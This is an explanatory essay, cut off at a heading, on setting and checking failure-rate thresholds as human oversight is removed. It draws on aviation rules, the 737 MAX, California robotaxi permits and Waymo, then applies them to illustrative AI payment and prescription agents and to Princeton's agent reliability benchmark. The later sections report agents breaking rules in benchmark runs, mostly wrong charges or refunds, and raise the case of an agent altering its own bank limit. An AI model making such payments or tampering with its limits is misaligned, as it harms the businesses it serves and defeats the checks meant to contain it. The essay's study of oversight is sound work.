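Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't supply the missing failure rate for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that the tests would take too long. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 114 years, and the zero-failure rule triples that. Butler and Finelli also explained why two shortcuts don't solve the problem. Estimating the failure rate from how quickly testers find bugs takes too long too when the rate is this low. Having separate teams write several versions of a program helps only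 if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take another infeasible test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a test without failures. If the tester begins with no view about the failure rate, and the program has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

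T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. Its chance of running a billion hours without a failure is one in a million. Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand can claim more. Littlewood and Strigini considered such reasons, including the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, and argued that none was strong enough to justify a claim so far beyond the test results.

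Some aircraft programs may well be this reliable, and neither paper shows that software can't be. But it is hard to know whether a program is this reliable before the aircraft carries passengers.

### An autopilot in cruise and a landing in fog

The class of a failure depends partly on whether a person can deal with it. If an autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, an alarm sounds and the pilots fly by hand. The same disconnection just above a runway in thick fog could kill everyone on board.

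An ordinary autopilot therefore has no single reliability target. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) lists crew action among the accepted ways to limit the effects of a failure, alongside backups and restrictions on how far the autopilot can move the controls. For takeoff and approach, the manufacturer has to evaluate whether pilots can do what the analysis assumes. The evaluation covers failures more likely than one in 10 million per hour, and any failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic if the pilots did nothing.

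The time pilots need to recover from a fault also limits how low they may use the autopilot. On approaches without vertical guidance, the minimum height for using an autopilot that doesn't contain its own failures is typically the greater of 50 feet and twice the height the aircraft would lose in the worst autopilot fault. If the aircraft would lose 80 feet before the pilot recovers, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot by 160 feet.

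Automatic landing systems fly the aircraft all the way to touchdown. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets numerical limits for two kinds of these systems in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the rules that follow it. A fail-passive system disconnects when it fails and leaves the aircraft steady, so the pilot can land or climb away. A fail-operational system can lose a component and still complete the landing.

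| System | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive | Loses automatic landing below decision height, where the pilot must be able to see enough to land | 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| Fail-operational | Loses the whole landing system below alert height, where the landing would continue after a first failure | "Extremely remote", or about 1 in 10 million |

In both cases the automatic system stops flying the aircraft close to the ground. The limit is once in 1,000 approaches if the design relies on the pilot to take over, and about 10,000 times stricter if it relies on the system to finish the landing. Removing the supervisor can thus move the same fault in the same equipment into a more severe class.

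The looser limit applies only when a fail-passive system disconnects cleanly. If the system could fail without detecting the fault and pull the aircraft off course, the pilot might not notice in time, so EASA holds undetected faults to the "extremely remote" standard too. Even for fail-operational systems, manufacturers still have to show that a crew can climb away safely after the system fails completely, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

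A factor of 10,000 also implies great confidence in pilots. Assuming every total loss of a fail-operational system ends in a crash, the two limits carry equal risk only if pilots mishandle no more than one in 10,000 clean disconnections. Flight tests of the manoeuvre typically consist of 10 climbs away from the runway, with simulator sessions where necessary, which is far too little testing to measure such a rate.

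A landing system can also work as designed and still land badly in a gust. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) accepts a one-in-a-million probability of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway, too far to one side, or too hard. For a wing tip, engine or propeller hitting the ground before the wheels, it accepts one in 10 million. Manufacturers show that they meet these limits by simulating landings with varied winds, weights and radio signals, then checking the simulation against about 100 real landings. A hundred good landings alone would support an upper limit of only 3% on the rate of bad ones. Relying on simulation for the rest of the evidence is reasonable because engineers understand the physics of aircraft well.

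EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing, and manufacturers can't count infrequent use toward meeting that requirement. For example, if pilots use the system on one landing in 100, the manufacturer can't divide the system's failure probability by 100.

*Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, by Norden of Airbus, describes an airline that counted five failures in 725 attempted automatic landings, a success rate of 99.3%. In one of the five, the system lost some of its redundancy at 500 feet. Because none of the failures had serious consequences, the 99.3% can't be compared with a limit for catastrophic conditions.

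Norden also described an approach to Singapore during which the radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway became unreliable. A red warning came on when the aircraft was about 200 feet above the ground. The crew, who could already see the runway, disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand without difficulty. In fog they would have had far less to guide them. Airports therefore use special procedures in low visibility to protect the beam from interference, which makes the fault rarer when pilots are least able to correct it.

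### The Boeing 737 MAX

Relying on the pilot is safe only if the pilot responds as the analysis assumes. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If specialists agree that the crew will recognise a failure and that responding won't overload them, the manufacturer can assume they will respond successfully. In the reviewer's formula from earlier, that amounts to setting the share of errors caught at 100%.

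Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", expecting pilots to recognise it within seconds as a familiar kind of fault and respond with a known procedure.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric motor it worked through, but then could not move the controls by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast.

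The NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by reproducing the tail movement that MCAS would cause. It had not simulated the broken sensor, which on the real flights also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to diagnose at once instead of one. Congressional investigators later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

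If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, its probability limit would have been 10,000 times stricter. More importantly, the single-failure rule would have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could cause it. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and allows MCAS to act only once each time the nose rises too high.

Congress responded with a 2020 law that led the FAA to stress documenting pilots' response times. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. If the consequences would be severe, they have to examine the warnings and the crew's likely response more closely, and change the system if the crew can't do what is needed.

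### A payment agent with and without a reviewer

The same method works for a software agent. Suppose the shop uses a second agent to pay its suppliers 50,000 times a year from an account that holds $2 million. The owner defines four classes and decides how often each failure condition may occur. All figures here are illustrative.

| Class | Meaning for the shop | Limit per payment | At 50,000 payments a year |
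|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Staff correct it in their normal work | 1 in 1,000 | 50 a year |
| Major | Costs up to $10,000 or disrupts deliveries | 1 in 50,000 | Once a year |
| Hazardous | Costs more than $10,000, but the shop survives | 1 in 1 million | Once in 20 years |
| Catastrophic | Closes the shop | 1 in 50 million | Once in 1,000 years |

Next, the owner lists the failure conditions. For autopilots, the FAA suggests a one-line form that names the failure, the phase of flight, the effect and whatever limits the effect. An entry for the shop might read: "A forged email changes a supplier's bank details during invoice processing, which sends $40,000 to a thief unless a reviewer catches the change by phoning the supplier before the payment is released."

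| Failure condition | With a reviewer who catches it | Without a reviewer | Limit becomes stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and invoices go unpaid | Minor | Major: suppliers stop delivering before anyone notices | 50 times |
| The agent pays a $3,000 invoice twice | Minor | Major | 50 times |
| A forged email diverts $40,000 | Minor | Hazardous | 1,000 times |
| The agent misreads an amount and pays out the whole balance | Minor | Catastrophic | 50,000 times |

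An error rate that is acceptable while someone checks an agent's work could be 50,000 times too high for the same agent once nobody checks it.

But the looser limit is justified only if the reviewer catches enough of the errors. If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the reviewer can't see that the bank details have changed, and the forged email remains hazardous. Even with the right information, a reviewer who catches a share c of the errors justifies a limit only 1 / (1 − c) times looser. To loosen the limit by a factor of 1,000, the reviewer must miss no more than one error in 1,000. The alert reviewer from earlier, who catches 70%, justifies a factor of only 3.3. The shop can measure the share its reviewer catches by planting errors.

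Aviation's failure probabilities leave out sabotage, but a business that uses an agent to pay invoices has to account for fraud. A thief who finds an email that fools the agent will send it again, so an error rate measured on last month's invoices may be a poor guide to next month's.

To prove that the agent misreads an amount no more than once in 50 million payments, the owner would need 150 million test payments without a failure. The owner would do better to make the failure less severe. The bank could refuse any payment above $10,000 from the agent and leave those to staff. A misread amount could then cost at most $10,000, which would make it a major failure with a limit of one in 50,000.

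One payment could now empty the account only if the agent made a mistake and the bank limit also failed. If the bank limit is not working at most one time in 1,000, the combined probability is 1 in 50 million, which meets the catastrophic limit. To keep the probability that low, the shop has to check for hidden failures, as aircraft makers do. If the bank limit silently stops working once in 20 years on average, the shop could check it often enough by trying each week to pay $10,001 into its own second account.

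The calculation assumes that the agent cannot change the bank limit and doesn't repeat the mistake on hundreds of smaller payments. If both assumptions hold, the owner needs 150,000 error-free test payments, a thousandth of the original number, to show that the agent misreads amounts rarely enough.

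## How do driving and aviation remove people in stages?

Regulators and companies in driving and aviation remove people in stages. They base each stage on test results and an argument for why the design is safe, not on a single number, and they keep the power to put the person back.

### California's three steps

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California must go through three steps under the state DMV's April 2026 rules. Before the first step, it must test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use.

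| Step | Who is watching | Test miles the company needs first | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | None on public roads | Free rides only |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 with a test driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | Free rides only |
| Deployment | Remote staff | Another 50,000 without a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles) | Paying passengers |

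Heavy vehicles are those rated at more than 10,000 pounds. Their developers can drive up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase outside California. The law firm Covington puts the total for the two phases at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one. It also notes that robotaxi companies need separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Before removing the driver, the company must set up a link between the car and its remote staff, and answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. Before deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define that phrase.

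### What the test miles can prove

Under the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles.

| Miles without a crash | Where California requires this mileage | Highest crash rate still possible, per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
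|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Changing a light vehicle's permit | 120 | 30 times |
| 50,000 | Each testing phase, light vehicles | 60 | 15 times |
| 100,000 | Both phases, light vehicles | 30 | 7 times |
| 500,000 | Each testing phase, heavy vehicles | 6 | 1.5 times |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the human rate comes from cars in cities and many trucks drive mainly on freeways.

An average driver would have an 82% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash, and a driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 13% chance. The miles don't have to be crash-free, because the company reports any crashes and the DMV judges them. In the first phase, the test driver also prevents some crashes that the car would have had on its own.

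The 50,000-mile requirement is better at catching common faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 miles on average has a 99% chance of appearing at least once over that distance. The requirement keeps out companies that have barely started, but a large company can meet it easily. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

### What a safety case adds

At every step the company must also describe its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The California DMV lists 14 elements the description must cover, including the design domain, testing, maintenance, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the company's response to incidents. For remote assistance, the company must give the average and maximum delay between the car and its helpers, and describe how it tested that the cars can cope with that delay.

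A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. For example, a company might support the claim that its cars obey school bus signals with recorded encounters, simulated encounters and a rule that the car requests remote assistance when it is uncertain. That rule works only if the remote worker answers correctly. Once the company has written down that assumption, a reviewer can ask how often workers answer incorrectly. This was the question that mattered in Austin, but a reviewer with only a 50,000-mile driving record would have had no reason to ask it if the record didn't include a school bus that left the car uncertain, and it might not have.

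The weakness is that the company writes the argument itself. The California DMV decided against prescribing a particular safety standard because several recognised approaches exist. It asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The department can request more information and bring in outside experts, but reviewers could still miss a weak test behind a persuasive document, especially if they don't ask for the underlying data.

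### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published its internal criteria for determining that a car is ready because, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the industry has no consensus on how to do this. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account and lists twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
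| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a model driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
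| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Road rules | Test scores and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
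| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after the company has acted on them |
| Field safety | Problems in service, including whether to suspend it |

Predicted collision risk comes closest to a reliability threshold, because it has a severity, a rate and a unit of exposure. But Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict any of the criteria are. They also say nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single figure. The specialists responsible for each method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

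The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the new version gradually, cap the miles the fleet may drive and divide those miles among cities. A cap limits the harm if a prediction is wrong. If the new version might have as many as 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of five million miles limits the expected number to one.

The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who developed and run the tests, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The company sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. California's review is a check on that decision, though the state has no numerical targets of its own.

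### The flight engineer

Early jet airliners typically had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air-pressure systems from a separate panel. By 1980 manufacturers had automated enough of this work to design large new jets for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected that two people would be overworked, and in 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute.

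The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement concluded in July 1981 that safety did not justify adding a third crew member to the new jets. Smaller jets had already flown with two pilots for years, and their accident records did not indicate that a third person made flying safer. The case was unusually easy because the task force could compare crews of two and three in airline service, and because the manufacturers had removed most of the flight engineer's work before eliminating the position.

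### Two engines over the ocean

Permission for long flights on two engines is tied much more closely to a measured failure rate. Regulators were removing spare engines rather than people, but they used the same staged approach. From 1953, American rules generally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and later allowed longer diversions.

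Under the current American rules, a manufacturer that relies on service experience needs at least 250,000 engine hours from aircraft with the same engines, though the FAA can accept fewer. The in-flight engine shutdown rate has to be low enough for the length of diversion. The last column below assumes that the two engines fail independently and that every diversion takes the longest time permitted.

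| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance per flight hour of losing one engine, then the other |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 400 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 900 million |

At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 engine hours would include about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But an engine with a shutdown rate 50% above the limit would still have a 24% chance of five or fewer. Airlines could collect this evidence safely, without having to count crashes, because losing one engine is seldom a disaster.

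The rules also restrict maintenance to keep engine failures independent, for example by limiting when one mechanic may do the same job on both engines. Airlines must investigate if their own engine shutdown rate rises too far. Extensive testing can take the place of service experience, as it did for the Boeing 777, which received 180-minute approval in 1995 before it had carried a paying passenger.

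### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that in some situations nobody could demonstrate equal safety. They gave three main reasons.

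The first is that a pilot may fall ill. In a simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten et al. found that sensors such as eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate than a colleague, particularly when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A colleague can see sweating or a change in skin colour and ask the pilot a question. Software that looks for illogical inputs is of little use during the hours when the pilot doesn't need to make inputs.

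The second is that pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport, and nobody noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks but not every decision.

The third is sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. In one experiment, most pilots found it difficult to follow a rule against helping for a fixed time after waking. A captain who has just heard about an engine failure is unlikely to wait. Current rules let a pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, but the new plan would leave the other pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, so the plan could also fail because the pilot flying alone needs the toilet.

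This evidence doesn't prove that the plan is unsafe, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems they intend to use, and one of the simulator experiments had few participants. Crews in that experiment handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. EASA has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA had decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend the change. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the cockpit would need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

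IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts the plan can ever be safe enough. Its members' jobs are at stake, just as manufacturers stand to gain from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. But doing without a second pilot is harder to justify than removing the flight engineer was, because much of the second pilot's job is to watch the first, and automating the aircraft's systems doesn't replace that.

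### When permission is withdrawn

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

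The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, which returned it to the first step. It never resumed driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The suspension was based partly on a flaw that the crash revealed in the fallback itself, not on a crash rate. Pulling over is normally how a driverless car makes itself safe. The company's failure to be open about the crash also mattered, because a regulator that relies on a company's own reports can't supervise a company it doesn't trust.

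The 2026 rules give the California DMV more options short of suspending a permit. It can limit the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a test driver again. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. The company gets its permission back once it satisfies the department that it has dealt with the problem, and the rules don't require it to drive any extra miles first.

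Aviation regulators also reduce or withdraw permissions. In 2018, the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140. Rolls-Royce, which made their engines, had warned that after one engine failed, prolonged high thrust could cause the other to fail too. Because the two failures were no longer independent, a low shutdown rate was not enough to justify the longer limit. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash.

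### Changed designs and replaced models

California requires a company to get an amended permit for seven kinds of change: a different SAE level, a new type of road, a speed increase of more than 15 mph, a new area, different operating hours, a new vehicle model and the removal of a stated restriction. For most light vehicles, the company has to drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case.

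The list doesn't include new versions of the driving software. The California DMV had also proposed requiring companies to resubmit their safety case within 10 business days of any material change to the case's core elements. It dropped the idea after commenters said that "material" was unclear and that the work could be a burden. Between applications, the department relies on regular data reports and its power to ask questions, so companies do most of the checking of new software.

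Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes repeated assessments, for example when the company enters a new city or adds a new vehicle. Waymo also reviews each new release. It combines tests of that release with data from earlier releases whose behaviour is still relevant, so it does not have to start again from zero miles.

When aircraft software changes, developers work out which requirements and code the change affects, then repeat the relevant checks. Evidence for the rest remains valid, but only if they have identified everything the change affects. Boeing failed to do that with the 737 MAX when it made MCAS more powerful during development without fully reassessing the danger.

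The method is difficult to apply to a software agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months. A new model may behave differently on any kind of request, so no part of the agent's judgement is clearly unaffected. Frequent replacement also leaves little time to collect evidence from real use. The shop's refund agent needs a month to handle the 300,000 refunds that would show it meets its limit for wrong payments. If the model changes every three months, that month is a third of the time each version is in use. The payment agent needs 150,000 payments without an error but handles only 50,000 a year, so the test would take three years and span 12 models.

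The shop therefore has to get most of its evidence from tests before it switches. It can run the old and new models on the same recorded requests and have someone read the cases where they differ. Two models with the same error rate may fail on different customers, which an average would hide. Evidence about the parts that haven't changed still counts. For example, the bank's $10,000 limit on the payment agent works whichever model the agent uses.

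A gradual release then limits the damage from errors that the tests missed. Suppose the new model sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person and the shop takes a week to find out. If the model handles all 10,000 daily refunds, it will make about 70 wrong payments in that week. If it handles only 100 a day, it will probably make one or none. The slower release takes longer to reveal the fault, but the fault affects fewer people before the shop can react.

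### Which errors a staged review can reveal

The length of each stage determines which errors people are likely to find before they reduce their oversight. Suppose a clinic introduces a software agent that prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the agent's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

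The table shows the chance that these reviews would reveal at least one error, assuming one prescription per patient and a physician who notices every mistake.

| Share of prescriptions with an error | Chance of an error in the first 100 | Chance of an error in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If the first 100 patients had no errors, that would show only that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be 0.6%. The stages are long enough to catch a system that often chooses the wrong cream, but they would probably miss a dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions in each weekly sample, it would take almost three years to check the 3,000 needed to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

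The clinic could still reasonably accept such short stages if the agent can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, because most mistakes would do limited harm. The same numbers would be far too small for a system that could prescribe blood thinners. A physician who reviews a decision afterwards can also correct a poor choice of acne cream more easily than a dangerous dose the patient has already taken.

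## How do software agents measure up against these thresholds?

In published tests, software agents fail far more often than any threshold in driving or aviation would allow. Strong models still fail about one task in five at a simulated airline service desk, while the shop's limit for payments to the wrong person is one in 100,000. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because test designers choose difficult tasks and many failures do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have made the most detailed attempt to judge agents the way engineers judge safety-critical machines.

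### Four properties from safety engineering

The Princeton team surveyed how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial process control. They found four recurring properties and turned them into twelve metrics for agents.

| Property | What a reliable agent does | How the team tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result each time it repeats a task | Run each task several times |
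| Robustness | Keeps working when conditions change | Reword requests, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Reports confidence that matches its results | Have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Breaks few rules, and does little harm when it does | Have another model check the record for broken rules |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, is a test for general assistants. The team used a set of 165 GAIA questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the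 correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answers.

### Consistency over repeated runs

To measure outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is:

(2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the refund agent handles the same request about a broken kettle five times. It scores 1 on that task if it succeeds every time, but also if it fails every time, because its behaviour is perfectly repeatable in both cases. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

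Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. One agent might always succeed on six of ten kinds of refund and always fail on the other four, which gives it an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. Another might succeed three times out of five on every kind, which gives it the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. The shop could use the first agent today by sending the four kinds it fails on to staff. It couldn't do that with the second agent, because any refund might be one of the failures.

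The paper specifies five runs per task, but the τ-bench scores on the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, are consistent with three. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) gives that figure. If each task was run three times, the accuracy and consistency scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku show roughly how many tasks each model completed in all, some or none of its runs.

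| Model | Successful runs out of 78 | Tasks it always got right | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 47 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

Over two years, most tasks moved from "never" to "always", while the number with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Tasks with mixed results make an agent hard to leave unsupervised, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

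Consistency was worse on GAIA's more open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 there, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, so it must have had mixed results on at least four questions in ten. The metric also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 0.33 over three runs and 0.2 over five, because a few random results sometimes agree.

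### Scores over two years

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The table shows this score and three of the underlying metrics. The figures come from the pages above, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
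|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
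| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. For example, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.04.

What counts as "small" depends partly on the scale, though. Claude 3 Haiku failed four runs in five on τ-bench and still scored 0.70 overall, because it failed consistently and because the robustness score compares an agent only with its own normal accuracy. Even a perfect agent could score only 0.30 higher, and GPT-5.5 closed more than half of that gap. An overall score of 0.89 is also not a success rate, so nobody can compare it with a limit on crashes or wrong payments.

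Calibration improved most clearly. It measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so the newer model's confidence was less useful for telling which tasks it had failed.

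For a shop that wants its agent to ask for help with difficult cases, discrimination matters more than calibration. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund may be perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't tell from those reports which 20% of refunds will go wrong.

The robustness scores look better than they should. The team made 20% of tool calls fail, with timeouts, server errors and similar faults, and GPT-5.5's accuracy didn't drop on either benchmark. But in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so the agent would have to handle an error in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the requests reduced accuracy more. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy on GAIA when the team rewrote questions the way hurried people type.

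The newest model in the study dates from May 2026. The final version has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 and predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 79.2% on the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which covers a successor to τ-bench, so newer models may still fail about one in five tasks of this kind. Faulty test questions could account for some of those failures, as they did in the original τ-bench.

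### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average, and GPT-5.5's results show why. The model broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs but still had a safety score of 0.96, which would have raised its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90 if included. The team instead treats any fall in safety as a reason to hold an agent back, whatever its other scores.

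Rule-breaking has become much rarer since Claude 3 Haiku, which broke a rule in 64% of its runs. OpenAI's figures show no sign of recent progress. GPT-5.2 broke rules in 5.1% of runs, but the gap between it and the model it is compared with is only one run.

GPT-5.5's remaining breaches had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a medium breach counts as 0.5, so at least one must have been in the highest class. Across all models, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the shop worries about. An older model, GPT-4o, judged the breaches and their severity, and the team acknowledges that such a judge makes mistakes.

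The team also recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. For example, a company could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a trial to live work. The team doesn't suggest specific minimums.

### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable would be enough to make them consistent only at the limit, where they never fail. Today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests. In the meantime, two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a company can use them.

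An agent with accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², and it has exactly this minimum when its chance of success is the same on every task.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

The reply is convincing at 80% accuracy, where consistency can vary widely, but much weaker at 99.9%, where accuracy alone guarantees a high consistency score. Measuring consistency separately would therefore add little for an agent that met the shop's limit. The severity of failures would still matter, because the one failure in 1,000 could be a late response or an emptied account.

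### Longer tasks

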